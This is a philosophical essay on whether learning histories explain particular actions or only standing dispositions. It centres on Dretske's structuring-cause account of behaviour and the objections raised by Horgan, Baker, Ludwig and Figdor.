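# Whether learning histories explain particular actions or only standing dispositions

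## How Dretske explains behaviour by learning

People ordinarily explain what someone did by giving that person's reasons, meaning what the person wanted and how they believed they could get it. Philosophers disagree over whether these explanations are causal and, if they are, how they fit with biological explanations of the same movements. In *Explaining Behavior*, Fred Dretske (1988) gave an influential answer. He held that an animal's beliefs explain its behaviour because past learning linked certain of its internal states to certain movements. Learning created these links because of what those states carried information about. The past events through which the animal acquired the links, its learning history, therefore help explain why it behaves as it does.

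Critics have replied that a learning history explains at most a standing disposition, a lasting tendency to respond in a certain way to a certain trigger. They say it doesn't explain the particular act, which is a single exercise of that tendency at a particular time. The dispute also applies to trained AI models, where the question is whether explaining a single output ever requires the history of the model's training. Dretske himself wrote about animals and people, and his account is easiest to understand by starting with them.

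### Reasons and nerve signals

*Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation* (Lockery and Stich 1989) begins its exposition of Dretske with one of his own examples. Fred, sitting in his living room, gets up and walks into the kitchen. The common-sense explanation is that he wanted a drink and thought there was still a beer in the fridge. Had he thought there was nothing to drink in the kitchen, he would have stayed where he was or looked elsewhere. Yet Fred's legs moved because his muscles contracted, and his muscles contracted because electrical impulses reached them from the central nervous system. Neuroscientists can hope to trace that whole sequence. If they succeed, biology will seem to have explained why Fred went to the kitchen, leaving nothing for his desire and belief to explain.

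Dretske did not accept this. Whatever biologists may come to tell him about his limbs, he wrote, "I remain the expert on what makes me move the way I do". He thought that giving up this authority would mean giving up a conception of ourselves as agents. But he wanted to keep it without denying the biology, so that both explanations could stand.

The philosopher Kirk Ludwig (1993) illustrates the difficulty in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior* with the example of raising his arm to turn on his computer. There is surely some neurophysiological explanation of the arm's motion, even if nobody can yet give it. If one event cannot have two separate causal explanations, we must reject either that explanation or the one that cites his purpose, and few people would reject the neurophysiological one.

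In an article for the Royal Institute of Philosophy, Dretske (2004) explained that materialists, who take mental states to be physical states of the brain, have a hard time saying how mental states could affect behaviour at all. They can reply that Fred's belief is one of the brain states that help to move his legs, but this doesn't show that what the belief is about makes any difference. A coin makes a vending machine release a can by its size, shape and density. Its monetary value plays no part in the mechanism, because that value depends on the coin's relation to people and institutions outside the machine. A belief seems to be in the same position. Its electrical and chemical properties act on the muscles, whereas its being about beer depends on how a state in Fred's head is related to something in the fridge. *It Is What You Think* quotes a line from 1990 in which Dretske compared this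 apparent irrelevance to that of a brick's having been made in Hoboken, which is no part of why the brick broke the window.

So Dretske has to show that what a belief is about makes a difference to what the believer does, which is harder than showing that beliefs are causes. He thought a theory of meaning could be rejected from the outset if it gave meanings no causal relevance. *Dretske and the causality of reasons* disputes that standard, arguing that his model may suit the meanings we assign to physical phenomena but not social phenomena, which come to us already interpreted. Dretske's main example, a rat, is a case of the first, simpler kind.

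### Behaviour as a process

Dretske begins with what we are trying to explain. "She raised her arm" implies "her arm rose", but her arm may also rise because somebody else lifts it. Ludwig rejects most of what Dretske builds on this difference but agrees that it is the right place to start. When we ask why her arm moved, we want the cause of an event, whereas asking why an agent did something, such as move her arm, seems to concern something with more structure, a causal process that has the movement as its outcome.

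Behaviour differs from mere bodily movement in where the cause lies. If Clyde pushes Bonnie's arm while she is driving, her arm moves, but the movement is not part of her behaviour. Likewise, if an experimenter takes hold of a rat's paw and presses it on a lever, the rat has not pressed the lever. In genuine behaviour, some event or state inside the organism is a salient cause of the movement. Dretske therefore uses "behaviour" for the whole process in which an internal state, C, causes a bodily movement, M, and not for M itself, which is the output of that process. Many behaviours also include effects outside the body. Lifting a cup, for example, includes the cup's going up, so C's causing M is only the first part of the behaviour.

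On this account, behaviour is an internal state C's causing a movement M, so explaining M does not yet explain the behaviour. An explanation of why a movement occurred need not explain why that state produces that movement. But neuroscientists can study the path from C to M just as they can study M, and Lockery and Stich expect that neurobiology could one day explain the whole process of a lever press, from the stimulation of the retina to the movement of the paw. Reasons have an explanatory role of their own only if that explanation would still leave out something about the process.

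### Triggering and structuring causes

Suppose the day grows warm and a friend's garage door opens by itself. The warmth bends a metal strip in the thermostat on his wall, the strip closes a circuit, and current runs to the motor that lifts the door. A visitor who knew this might still wonder why the thermostat controls the garage door and not the furnace, the air conditioner or the doorbell. Perhaps the friend found that an open garage cools the house, wanted to let the dog out in warm weather, or did it as a joke. The electrical account is the same in each case, so the visitor could not learn the reason from it, however detailed it was.

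Dretske calls the rise in temperature the triggering cause, the event that starts the process at a given time. The friend's rewiring is the structuring cause, which is whatever arranged the system so that this trigger produces this effect and not another. Identifying the structuring cause gives a contrastive explanation of why C leads to M rather than to some other movement, M′.

Ludwig describes the relation between triggering and structuring causes more exactly. Someone's past movements explain why his thermostat turns on the heater, and not the washing machine, when the temperature falls below 68 degrees Fahrenheit. Those movements were themselves an ordinary trigger, and their effect was to link the thermostat to the heater. They count as a structuring cause only in relation to a later type of effect, the heater's coming on, for which the link is a necessary background condition. On this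 reading, a structuring cause contributes to the later effect by producing a condition that the later trigger needs in order to work. The installer's work is therefore also an indirect cause of the heater's coming on tonight.

Dretske kept the distinction for the rest of his career, though he changed the wording somewhat. *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (Dretske, 2004) describes triggering causes as the events or conditions that an effect regularly follows, and structuring causes as "events that cause a triggering cause to produce its effect". In its computer example, moving the mouse triggers the movement of the cursor, and the structuring causes are conditions of hardware and programming. *Triggering and Structuring Causes* (Dretske, 2010), a short handbook chapter, has a separate section on each kind of causal explanation.

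The computer example does not quite fit the definition. A structuring cause is defined as an event, like the friend's afternoon with the wiring, but the hardware and the program are standing conditions, present when the cursor moves. For most purposes it does not matter whether "structuring cause" refers to the present arrangement or to whatever produced it. It does matter for an animal, because the present arrangement is a state of its nervous system, which a biologist could in principle describe without knowing anything about the animal's past. Only what produced that arrangement is a learning history, and the example of the rat shows that the 1988 account needs "structuring cause" to be read in this sense.

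### Indication

Dretske wants to show that what an internal state is about can figure in a structuring explanation. For this he needs a relation between internal states and the world that does not already presuppose a mind, and he calls it indication. In Ludwig's formulation, a state C indicates a condition F just in case the probability of F, given C and certain fixed background conditions B, is one:

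P(F | C, B) = 1.

Lockery and Stich describe indication more loosely, as a strong or lawful correlation between the indicator and what it indicates. A tree whose fifth ring is its widest grew most vigorously in its fifth year, and the ring indicates this whether or not anyone cuts the trunk and looks.

Indication differs from meaning in two ways that matter for the rest of the account. First, on the strict definition, indication cannot be false, because a state that occurs without F does not indicate F. A belief can be false, and anything that can represent something can also misrepresent it. Second, indication is "promiscuous", in Lockery and Stich's word. A state typically indicates many conditions at once, whereas a belief is usually about something in particular. If the tree stood in dry country, for example, the same wide ring indicates both vigorous growth and heavy rainfall that year.

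Dretske closes both gaps with the notion of a function. C represents F when C has the function of indicating F, and a thing can have a function that it fails to perform, as a stuck fuel gauge does. In the thermostat, the function comes from an engineer, who connected the strip to the furnace because the strip's curvature indicates the temperature. Indication is already part of this structuring explanation, since the strip controls the furnace because of what its curvature indicates. But the explanation relies on the engineer's beliefs and purposes, which are the sort of thing Dretske set out to explain, so he needs a case in which nobody makes the connection.

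### The rat, the light and the lever

He finds it in operant conditioning, training in which a reward depends on what the animal does. A rat is in a box with a lever and a light. Food arrives only if the rat presses the lever while the light is on.

At the start, the light comes on and the rat sees it. At least one of the rat's internal states, and probably many, indicates that the light is on, but none of them yet makes the rat press the lever. As the rat moves about, its paw eventually happens to push the lever down while the light is on, and food drops. As this happens again and again, one of the states that indicate the light, call it C, gradually comes to produce M, the paw movement that pushes the lever down.

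C came to control M because the rat got food only if it pressed the lever while the light was on, and C was the state that occurred when the light was on. Other internal states, some of which perhaps indicated a sound or a smell, might have gained control of the paw instead, but then the rat would have pressed at times when pressing brought no food. If food had not depended on the light, C would not have come to control M. So the fact that C indicates the light is an essential part of the explanation of why C causes M. In this process, which Dretske calls recruitment, learning gives an indicator control over a movement because of what it indicates.

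Nobody in this example has to understand what C indicates. The experimenter makes food depend on the light, but never touches the rat's nervous system and need not know which state C is. The experimenter differs in this way from the thermostat's engineer. A wild environment in which ripe fruit follows some visible sign could have the same effect.

When C is recruited, it acquires a function and therefore a meaning. Of all the conditions C indicates, it now has the function of indicating the one whose indication explains why C controls M. Dretske writes that "C acquires its semantics, a genuine meaning, at the very moment" when its indicating F becomes relevant to explaining what it does. From then on, C can be wrong. If a reflection produces C while the light is off, the rat presses, having misrepresented the state of the light.

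Dretske is willing to call such a state a belief, or at least a proto-belief. He takes from Frank Ramsey and David Armstrong the idea that a belief is a map by which we steer. On his account, C is a map because the rat uses the information C carries to steer. Beliefs, he says, "are precisely those internal structures that have acquired control over output" because of what they indicate when they are working properly. Fred's belief about the beer differs from the rat's about the light chiefly in belonging to a much larger network of other beliefs.

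A belief alone doesn't make anyone act, and Fred went to the kitchen partly because he was thirsty. Dretske brings in desire through the other half of the training, the results of the movement. For C to be recruited as a cause of M, C must indicate the light and M must have a result that tends to strengthen the link from C to M. Food does this for a hungry rat, but a puff of dust presumably would not. As Ludwig reports the view, a pure desire for some stimulus R is the animal's tendency to link an indicator to a movement when making that movement while the indicator occurs results in R. The fact that the animal wants R in particular is then also part of why C came to cause M. The belief and the desire thus belong to a single structuring explanation. The rat presses when the light is on because C indicated the light and because pressing in that condition brought food, which the rat desires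 in this sense.

### What happens in the nerve cells

Dretske's account requires nervous systems to have identifiable states that indicate outside conditions and sites whose activity produces particular movements. It also requires learning to connect the two selectively. If neurobiologists found nothing of the kind, the reconciliation of reasons and biology would fail on the biological side. Lockery and Stich reviewed the evidence available in 1989.

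Strong evidence already existed for both the indicators and the movement sites. Vernon Mountcastle's work on touch in the 1950s, and David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's on vision, had shown that states of the central nervous system vary with particular stimuli. Physiologists had also known since Charles Sherrington's time that stimulating the right region of the brain or spinal cord can be enough to produce a twitch, a scratch or a blink.

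The joining was harder, because researchers knew very little about the mechanism of operant conditioning, the form of learning on which Dretske's example depends. Lockery and Stich turned to classical conditioning, where the reward or punishment follows a stimulus no matter what the animal does, as meat powder followed the bell for Pavlov's dog. They argue that this difference does not affect the form of the explanation. In both kinds of training, many indicators might gain control over a movement, and the one that does is the one that indicates the stimulus correlated with reinforcement.

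The best-studied case was *Aplysia*, a marine mollusc. If something touches its siphon, a fleshy spout, the animal draws its gill into a cavity on its back. Sensory neurons from the siphon connect directly to the motor neurons that withdraw the gill. A shock to the tail produces a much stronger withdrawal and can serve as the reinforcer. In experiments published in 1983, two groups of researchers paired activity in one siphon sensory neuron with tail shock and left another unpaired. Afterwards, only the paired neuron produced a stronger gill response. Later work located the change at the junction between the sensory neuron and the motor neuron.

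Each of these more than twenty sensory neurons responds to touch on a particular region of the siphon, so each is an indicator in Dretske's sense. In the model Lockery and Stich describe, another neuron responds to the tail shock and strengthens only the connection from the sensory neuron whose activity accompanied the shock. They see a striking formal similarity between this process and recruitment, and they seem to be right.

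The biology differs from the thermostat in one respect. The friend who wired his garage door added a new wire, whereas learning in *Aplysia*, and apparently in a range of other species, strengthens connections that already exist. Lockery and Stich reply that Dretske can accept this without loss. He needs only that one C was selected over another because of what it indicates, whether learning creates a new connection or strengthens an old one.

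That seems right, but the *Aplysia* result bears on a slightly different question from the one Dretske asks about the rat. The touched mollusc withdrew its gill both before and after training, and only one movement is involved. The training explains why this sensory neuron, and not its neighbour, now produces such a strong withdrawal. In the rat, a state comes to produce a movement that it did not produce before, and Dretske wants to know why it produces that movement and not another. So there was good evidence for the selective recruitment of indicators, but the evidence that the same mechanism selects among movements rested on the formal analogy and on theoretical models that build operant conditioning out of classical principles. Lockery and Stich themselves say that it was too early to tell how general the mechanism would prove.

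### Which condition the state represents

Lockery and Stich were less happy with the step from recruitment to belief. Their objection uses an example of Dretske's. Monarch butterflies store a noxious substance from the milkweed they feed on, and a bird that eats one soon learns to avoid monarchs. Viceroy butterflies look like monarchs but don't store the substance, and the bird avoids them too. Suppose the bird, while learning, also ate a viceroy or two and one monarch that happened to be harmless. Some state C in the bird now makes it avoid such butterflies. C is correlated with monarchs, with the larger class of monarchs and viceroys, and with the smaller class of noxious monarchs. Lockery and Stich ask which of these C represents.

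Dretske's rule is that C represents the thing whose indication explains why C controls the movement. Only the noxious monarchs punished the bird, so the rule appears to select them. Lockery and Stich find this implausible and use the rat to show why. If the experimenter rewards lever presses only some of the time when the light is on, the same reasoning implies that C represents only those flashes of light on which a press earned food. But the rat also presses during the other flashes, and on any sensible theory it has learned something about the light in general. If C instead represents whatever sets it off, then the bird's state represents monarchs and viceroys alike and is never mistaken. Human beliefs are more fine-grained and more fallible than this. Oedipus, for example, believed that Jocasta would be a good person for him to marry without believing that his mother would be.

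The objection is a serious problem for Dretske's theory of what beliefs are about, but much less of one for his use of learning history. Whichever class of butterflies C represents, the bird avoids them because of what happened to it when C occurred in the past, and Lockery and Stich accept explanations of that form for animals. They write that even a complete neurobiological account of every step from stimulus to response would not explain why only one of two genetically identical rats responds to the light by pressing. For that we need the history of the two animals and the environments in which they lived. One could add that a neurobiologist who compared the rats would find that their neural connections differ, but could not tell from the connections why they differ.

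### Why Dretske thinks that this explains what the animal does

It is now possible to say why Dretske took himself to have explained the rat's behaviour, and not just the origin of its wiring. The reasoning, in the terms used so far, is this:

1. To ask why the rat pressed the lever is to ask about its behaviour, and its behaviour is C's causing M.
2. To ask why C causes M, when reasons are wanted, is to ask why C leads to M and not to some other movement.
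3. C leads to M because C indicated that the light was on, in a period when pressing with the light on brought food.
4. Therefore what C indicated explains why the rat pressed the lever.

On this view, to explain the wiring is to explain the behaviour, because the behaviour consists in C's causing M. Dretske can also fully accept the neurophysiologist's explanation of how the light produced C and how C produced the movement of the paw. In the wording of the 2004 paper, representational facts can be structuring causes of behaviour even though biological events trigger it. This also removes much of the force of the worry about the coin and the brick, which was that a relation to something outside the body could not help to move a muscle. On Dretske's account it does not have to, because the relation between C and the light had its effect earlier, during training, by determining which internal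 state would move the muscle.

Ludwig credits the theory with making sense of the special form of our questions about action, giving reasons something to explain that neurophysiology does not already cover, and including a naturalistic theory of representation. He calls it the most promising account so far of how psychology could escape exclusion by neurophysiology, but argues that it fails, partly because C seems to get its meaning only once it already causes M.

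The first premise rests on the difference between raising and rising, and a fair amount of neurobiology supports the third. The argument depends mostly on the second. We can ask what set a process off, or why it runs from this state to this movement, and Dretske needs us to be asking the latter when we ask for an agent's reasons. The comparison of the twin rats supports his view, since both see the same light and only their histories differ. But if we compare the trained rat now with the same rat a minute ago, when it was sitting still, its history is virtually the same at both times and the obvious difference is that the light has come on.

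"C causes M" is also ambiguous. It may mean that states of one type regularly cause movements of another, or that one particular state caused one particular movement. In setting out the view, Ludwig uses the letters in both ways and leaves it to the context to show which he intends. Training plainly bears on the regularity, but many of Dretske's readers disagreed with him about whether it also bears on the single press. Figdor (2003) reports in *Can mental representations be triggering causes?* that they had wanted an account of what content does in each particular case.

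## The objection that learning explains the wiring and not the act

Suppose that Fred goes to the kitchen at nine o'clock one evening and somebody asks why. He wanted a drink and thought there was a beer in the fridge. According to Dretske, what Fred's belief is about matters to this explanation because of learning that happened long before, which connected states of that kind with movements of that kind. Critics object that whatever Fred had learned by nine, he had also learned by half past eight, when he was still sitting in his chair. His learning also bears on this trip in the same way as on yesterday's and tomorrow's. Someone who asks why he went to the kitchen just then seems to want a cause that was active at that moment, but the learning ended years earlier.

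### Why this run, and why now

Richardson (1996), in *Meaning, Functions, and the Promise of Indicator Semantics*, illustrates Dretske's theory with a simpler agent, his cat Zoey. As a kitten, Zoey found food whenever she checked her dish after hearing food poured into it. The internal state that registered the sound became a switch for her behaviour, and she now comes running every time she hears it.

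For the critics, the problem is "every time". If Zoey runs to her dish at seven this evening, her meals as a kitten help explain the run, but they explain hundreds of other runs equally well. Richardson also supposes that the sound of marbles being poured could set off the same state. If somebody pours marbles at eight and Zoey runs again, her early history is the same as it was at seven, although the first run got her some supper and the second was a mistake. An explanation of the run at eight therefore has to mention the marbles.

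Dretske could accept all of this, because he never claimed that a learning history determines when an animal acts. *Metaphysical worries* reads him as attributing the timing of a bodily motion to its physical triggers. If the critics meant only that Zoey's early life doesn't explain why she ran at seven and not at six, Dretske would already agree with them.

But people also give reasons to explain when somebody acted. Suppose that at nine Fred's flatmate mentions that there is one beer left, and Fred gets up. He gets up then, and not half an hour earlier, because he has only just learned about the beer. This ordinary explanation seems to depend on what the news was about, since Fred would have stayed in his chair if his flatmate had mentioned a lemon. But on Dretske's division of labour, biological events explain the timing, and what the belief is about plays no part in explaining it.

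The critics can accept that Fred's belief moved his legs at nine o'clock, since for Dretske the belief is C, the state of Fred's brain that moved them. They ask what role C's being about beer played. Dretske uses a fact about what C indicated to explain how C came to be connected with the legs. Once that connection exists, C's electrical and chemical properties are enough to move the legs, and it is hard to see what C's being about beer adds that evening.

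Ludwig has a version of the complaint that appeals to what people are interested in. He says that on Dretske's account, asking for someone's reasons is asking for facts about their learning history, but a moment's reflection on how we ask about the people around us shows that we aren't asking about their distant past. He doesn't rest his case on this intuition, probably rightly. Someone who asks what is in a glass and hears "water" may have no interest in hydrogen, but the answer still concerns something partly made of it. In the same way, "he thought there was a beer" might refer to a state whose being about beer consists in facts about the past, whether or not the person asking cares about them. The example of the flatmate's news is harder for Dretske because it depends on what would have happened if the news had been different, not on anybody's interests.

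Ludwig also says that the causal job of an explanation by reasons is to explain why this behaviour occurred "rather than some other or none". This description shows how close the two sides are. Dretske's theory was built for the first contrast, since the rat's history explains why C produces a lever press and not a sneeze. "Or none" can mean two things. If the question is why the rat responds to the light at all, when an untrained rat would ignore it, its training is again the answer. If the question is why the rat is pressing now, when a minute ago it was doing nothing, the answer must include the fact that the light has come on. Dretske's critics think that reasons should help answer this last question too.

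### Horgan's two problems

Terence Horgan made the objection in *Actions, Reasons, and the Explanatory Role of Content*, his chapter of *Dretske and His Critics* (1991), and Dretske replied in the same volume. On Horgan's view, a structuring cause explains how an agent came to have a certain connection between inner states and movements, but someone who asks for the agent's reasons wants to know why the agent did this particular thing on this occasion.

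Horgan also argued that Dretske had conflated two problems. One is competition from neuroscience, and the other is that what a belief is about depends on things outside the head. Dretske admitted that he had not distinguished the two.

Either problem could arise without the other. If what a belief is about depended only on the shape of some molecule in the brain, nothing outside the head would matter to its content. But if physiologists could explain all of Fred's movements by electrical properties, the fact that his belief is about beer would still play no part in explaining them. If instead one twitch in Fred's leg had no sufficient physical cause, his reasons would not have to compete with a complete physical explanation of that twitch. It would still be hard to understand how a relation between Fred's head and a bottle in the next room could move a muscle.

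Dretske's answer to the problem about outside relations looks better than his answer to the problem of competition. The rat's internal state did gain control of the paw because of how it was related to the light. His answer to the problem of competition is that reasons and physiology explain different things. That is plausible for the standing connection, since a physiologist can trace the path from C to M without knowing how it got there. It is much less plausible for a single trip to the kitchen. A physiologist who knew enough about Fred's nerve cells at nine o'clock could apparently tell us why C caused M then, and physiology would again compete with reasons as an explanation. So although Dretske's admission did not concede that Horgan was right about particular acts, it makes it easier to see that Dretske needed some way for an old structuring cause to help explain a new and particular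 event.

### Baker's criticisms

Baker's *Dretske on the explanatory role of belief* (1991) also criticised the theory. Dretske's short reply, *How Beliefs Explain: Reply to Baker*, directly followed it in the same volume of *Philosophical Studies*. Richardson discusses a charge of circularity under Baker's name, which is close to Ludwig's complaint that C gets its meaning only once it already causes M. This charge differs from Horgan's because a philosopher could accept it and still think that histories explain particular acts.

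Together, though, the two charges leave Dretske fewer replies than either does alone. While the rat is still learning, C does not yet have its meaning, so that meaning can't explain how C came to be connected with the paw. Once the rat has learned, C has its meaning, but the connection already exists. If C's meaning explains anything, then, it has to explain the rat's later presses, each of which is a particular act. Someone who gives up the claim that meaning explains the original wiring therefore can't also set aside the question about single presses.

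A defender of Dretske might reply that C's meaning is present whenever the trained rat presses the lever, because C has had its function since the training. That is true, but a property can be present without having any effect. A coin has its monetary value when it drops into a vending machine, for example, but that value doesn't affect how the machine responds.

Baker (1995) objects to more than Dretske's theory of learning. In *Content and causation*, she treats him as one of several philosophers who hold what she calls the Standard View, on which beliefs, if there are any, are internal states that science can recognise. Defenders of this view have to show how physical states can have content in a way that lets beliefs explain causally. She considers three attempts. William Lycan gives brain states a syntax, Jerry Fodor introduces a "narrow" kind of content, and Dretske appeals to indication.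 She finds all three unsatisfactory, and their technical difficulties seem to her insoluble.

*How beliefs explain* (1995), a later chapter of the same book, *Explaining Attitudes*, rejects the assumption behind all three. It maintains that beliefs do not explain by virtue of being brain states, and would not even if they were brain states. The chapter notes that people spend a great deal of money looking for causal answers to questions such as why working-class voters defected from the Democratic Party or why the deficit grew. It rejects strict conditions on which properties may figure in a causal explanation, because they would also rule out many explanations outside psychology that everybody accepts.

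If that is right, we can explain why Fred went to the kitchen at nine by saying that he had just learned there was a beer left, whether or not anyone can say how his belief is related to his synapses. We don't need to look to his childhood or his nerve cells for what makes this an explanation.

Dretske would not have been satisfied with this, I suspect largely because he never doubted that such explanations succeed.

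He wanted to know how they could succeed in a creature made of nerve cells, and saying that they do succeed does not answer that question. But the chapter's argument does raise some difficulty for him. If the comparison with voters and deficits is fair, a theory in which a belief's content explains only the believer's wiring loses an explanation that people already had.

### The bomb in the general's car

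Dretske's most direct answer to the complaint about remote causes is an example in *Mental Events as Structuring Causes of Behavior* (1993). A man wires a bomb to the ignition of a general's car, and the bomb goes off when the general later turns the key. Turning the key is the triggering cause of the explosion, and the wiring is its structuring cause. The man finished his part before the general reached the car and may be far away when the bomb explodes. He still caused the explosion, and an investigator who wanted to know who was responsible would need to identify him.

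The explosion is a particular event. If the man's earlier wiring helped cause it, a structuring cause can help cause a particular event even if it ended before the trigger arrived. In the rat's case, the training corresponds to the wiring, the light to the key, and this afternoon's lever press to the explosion. So the critics can't dismiss the training merely because it happened a long time ago.

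Their second complaint was that a learning history explains every later act alike. The bomb is a less helpful example here because it can go off only once. Suppose instead that a practical joker connects the ignition to a loud horn, which then sounds every morning. The joker's work explains Tuesday's blast and Wednesday's equally well. He still seems to have caused Tuesday's blast, and telling this to a neighbour who didn't know about the joke would explain why the horn sounded that day. So a cause can be common to many events and still be a cause of each. Dretske seems to have the stronger argument on this point.

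The example is persuasive partly because of two features that the rat's training lacks. The first is that the man meant to kill the general, and we look for him partly because we want somebody to blame. The second is that the car's wiring was abnormal. If a mouse had gnawed the insulation and the car had caught fire when the general turned the key, we would still single out the gnawing among the causes of the fire, because turning a key doesn't normally set a car on fire. In the laboratory, the experimenter takes the trained rat's wiring for granted from one trial to the next, while the light varies. The intuition that the bomber is *the* cause therefore doesn't carry over to the training, although the more modest claim that he is *a* cause does.

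Ludwig says that a structuring cause and a triggering cause are causes of the same thing. On this view, the bomber and the general's turning the key both helped to cause one explosion. This fits Dretske's reply to the critics, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that psychology and physiology don't compete because they explain different things. If the training helped to cause the same movement that the nerve signals caused, we need another reason to think that the training explains anything the nerve signals don't.

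Dretske's 2004 definition suggests a way to distinguish the two. On this definition, the bomber caused the turning of the key to set off the explosion. That is a particular occurrence, since the key was turned once and set off one explosion. Similarly, the rat's training could be a cause of C's causing M this afternoon, which is what Dretske means by the rat's behaviour on this occasion. On this reading, there is a particular process for the history to explain, and not only a general tendency.

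A physiologist could still object that, once the key was turned, the explosion depended only on the wiring as it was that morning, whoever had installed it. This raises the question of whether the present wiring screens off the past. Even if that objection fails, the bomb example shows only that structuring causes are causes of particular events, not that reasons are structuring causes. If somebody asks why the bomb went off at five past eight, we say that the general turned the key then, and we don't mention the bomber. Yet when somebody asks why Fred went to the kitchen at nine, we do mention his reasons.

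### Whether reasons can explain the timing

Dretske has a fairly good reply here. "He has just found out that there is a beer left" may combine two explanations. "Just found out" identifies the trigger, which is the beginning of a certain state in Fred at nine. "That there is a beer left" identifies the state by what it is about, and for Dretske, what a state is about is closely connected to why it has its effects. Ordinary speakers have no reason to separate the two explanations, since they can't see the state and have no other name for it.

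This reply also answers the lemon example. If the flatmate had mentioned a lemon, Fred's brain would have entered a different state, one that his past had not connected with walking to the fridge, so he would have stayed in his chair. Different news would have had a different effect, but the difference in content comes with a difference in the brain, which is enough to account for what Fred does. The example does not show that content had an additional effect at nine o'clock.

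The reply should satisfy critics who wanted an account of why we cite reasons when someone has just acted. But some also wanted C's being about beer to make a difference within the single episode in which C moves Fred's legs. According to the reply, it makes no such difference. It helps explain how C came to have the power to move his legs, and we can use it to identify which state was at work that evening.

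Dretske does not seem to have accepted the stronger demand. He continued to answer critics, including Andrew Melnyk and Paul Noordhof in 1996, and in 2004 he still attributed the triggering to biological events.

### Figdor's repair

Carrie Figdor accepts the complaint that Dretske left out what content does in each particular case, and she tries to answer it using parts of his own theory. In her 2003 article, she asks whether mental representations can be triggering causes, a role Dretske had left to biology.

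Figdor starts from Dretske's refusal to reduce behaviour to bodily movement, and argues that the same non-reductive metaphysics can be extended to the intentional states that cause behaviour. A belief would then be no more reducible to a nerve-cell state than a lever press is to a paw movement. This allows content to be a property of the belief at the time of the act. If the rat's belief were simply the nerve-cell state C, then C's electrical properties would seem to do all the causing, and the belief's being about the light would be a further fact about where C came from. If the belief is something more than C, its being about the light may be one of the properties through which it causes the act.

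The repair gives the critics the kind of explanation they asked for, but it brings back both of the problems Horgan distinguished. If a belief helps cause a single paw movement through its content, it explains something that the nerve signals also explain. Figdor then needs the non-reductive metaphysics to show that the two explanations do not compete, and a philosopher who thinks that beliefs just are brain states will not accept that metaphysics.

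The other problem is that if the rat's belief gets its content from that training, and the content is to play a causal role this afternoon, then a property that depends on what happened weeks ago has to make a difference now. Dretske treated reasons as structuring causes to avoid saying this. On Figdor's proposal, learning could still explain how the rat came to have a belief about the light, but the belief would explain the press, and the history would be one step further back in the explanation than Dretske put it.

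## Whether meaning or past correlation does the explaining

If the rat's training explains why it presses the lever, we can still ask which fact about the training explains this. C indicated the light throughout the training, but it did not mean that the light was on until the end. When we give the rat's reason, we say that it thought the light was on, so we cite C's meaning. But perhaps the earlier correlation between C and the light explains the wiring, and the meaning is only another result of the same training.

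This matters a good deal to Dretske. *Dretske and the causality of reasons* quotes a 1989 passage in which he wrote that if reasons aren't causes, one of the chief motives for believing in them vanishes.

### Baker's circle

Baker argued that Dretske's account of meaning is circular. Richardson, whose 1996 text is a master's thesis, sets out the charge as two claims and accepts that they are a real problem for the theory in its original form. Put more simply, the claims are:

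(a) C has its meaning because it gained control of M.

(b) C gained control of M because of its meaning.

Dretske needs (b), because otherwise C's meaning would make no difference to what the rat does. He doesn't state (a) explicitly, since he says that C gets its meaning from its function of indicating the light. But on his account C acquires that function only when learning gives it control of the paw, so he seems committed to (a) as well. Baker saw a sign of the trouble in the way Dretske sometimes writes that C means F because it has the function of indicating F, and sometimes writes as though indicating F were enough for C to mean F.

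Dretske answered that C gains its function and its control of the paw at the same time. This doesn't help much, because gaining both at once doesn't show that the function explains the control. Someone becomes a member of a club when the club admits her, but the club can't have admitted her because she was a member.

The fact that training is gradual doesn't help either. After twenty rewarded presses, C has some control of the paw and so perhaps some meaning, but that meaning doesn't help explain why the twenty-first reward strengthens the connection further. Like the first reward, which came when C meant nothing, the twenty-first strengthens the connection because C occurred, the rat pressed and food arrived.

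Dretske could escape the circle by giving up (b) and saying only that learning recruited C because C indicated the light. Then the indication explains the recruitment, and the recruitment explains the meaning. But the meaning explains neither the indication nor the recruitment.

### Ludwig's dilemma

Ludwig objects that C gets its meaning only once it already causes M. In his view, C was wired to M because it indicated the light during training.

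He then asks what happens if we take Dretske's definition of meaning and put it into an explanation that cites a reason. Slightly simplified, the definition is that C represents F if and only if C causes some bodily movement because C indicated F. The argument runs as follows:

1. Whatever explains why C causes M also explains why C causes some bodily movement.
2. According to Dretske, C causes M because C represents F.
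3. By the definition, C therefore causes M because (C causes some bodily movement because C indicated F).
4. From 1 and 3, C causes some bodily movement because (C causes some bodily movement because C indicated F).
5. But if the statement in brackets is true, C causes some bodily movement because C indicated F, and not because of the whole statement in brackets.

So if step 4 is true, it is false. Ludwig thinks Dretske has confused two levels of fact. C indicated the light, and that fact can explain the wiring. But the further fact that it explains the wiring is a fact about an explanation, which is the wrong sort of fact to explain the wiring as well.

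Dretske could reasonably object to step 1. Fred's preference for the taste of beer may explain why he took a beer rather than a lemonade, but it doesn't explain why he took a drink at all. Dretske wants to know why C leads to M rather than to some other movement, so he may deny that the answer must also explain why C causes any movement. But this doesn't help him much, because the statement in brackets is only that C came to cause some movement or other, which doesn't explain why the movement was M. If he names M in the definition, step 3 becomes "C causes M because (C causes M because C indicated F)". That has the same fault as step 4, and it no longer depends on step 1.

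The other way out is to change the definition so that C represents F if and only if C indicated F in the past. Meaning then comes early enough to explain the wiring, but almost everything that has lasted any length of time has indicated something. A wide tree ring would represent a wet year, and also everything else it ever indicated. Dretske brought in functions partly to avoid this result. So he has to choose between a definition on which meaning can't explain the wiring and one on which nearly everything has a meaning.

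### Giving C a meaning before it moves anything

One way to answer both Baker and Ludwig would be to show that C already had its meaning when learning connected it with the paw. In his reply to Baker, Dretske suggested something like this by separating the role that gives C its meaning from a role that its meaning explains. Suppose the trained rat later learns to turn a wheel when the light is on. C already means that the light is on, so perhaps its meaning helps explain why it comes to control the wheel-turning. According to Richardson, Baker showed in 1995 that Dretske can't say this while also holding (a). Even if he could, the meaning would explain why the rat turns the wheel but not its original habit of pressing the lever.

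Richardson therefore rejects (a). He imagines a brain mechanism that recruits every internal state that carries information about the world, because information is useful in general. Each recruited state has what he calls a standby function, which is to indicate a particular condition and remain available until the animal needs that information. At this stage the state has a meaning but no connection with any movement. On Richardson's account, learning can later connect it with a movement because of what it already means.

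Richardson's evidence comes from brain development. Newborn babies have far more synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, than they will keep. Synapses that often carry sensory signals become stable, and those that never carry them disappear. Richardson treats synapses as indicators and takes the loss of the unused ones to show that each had a job from the start.

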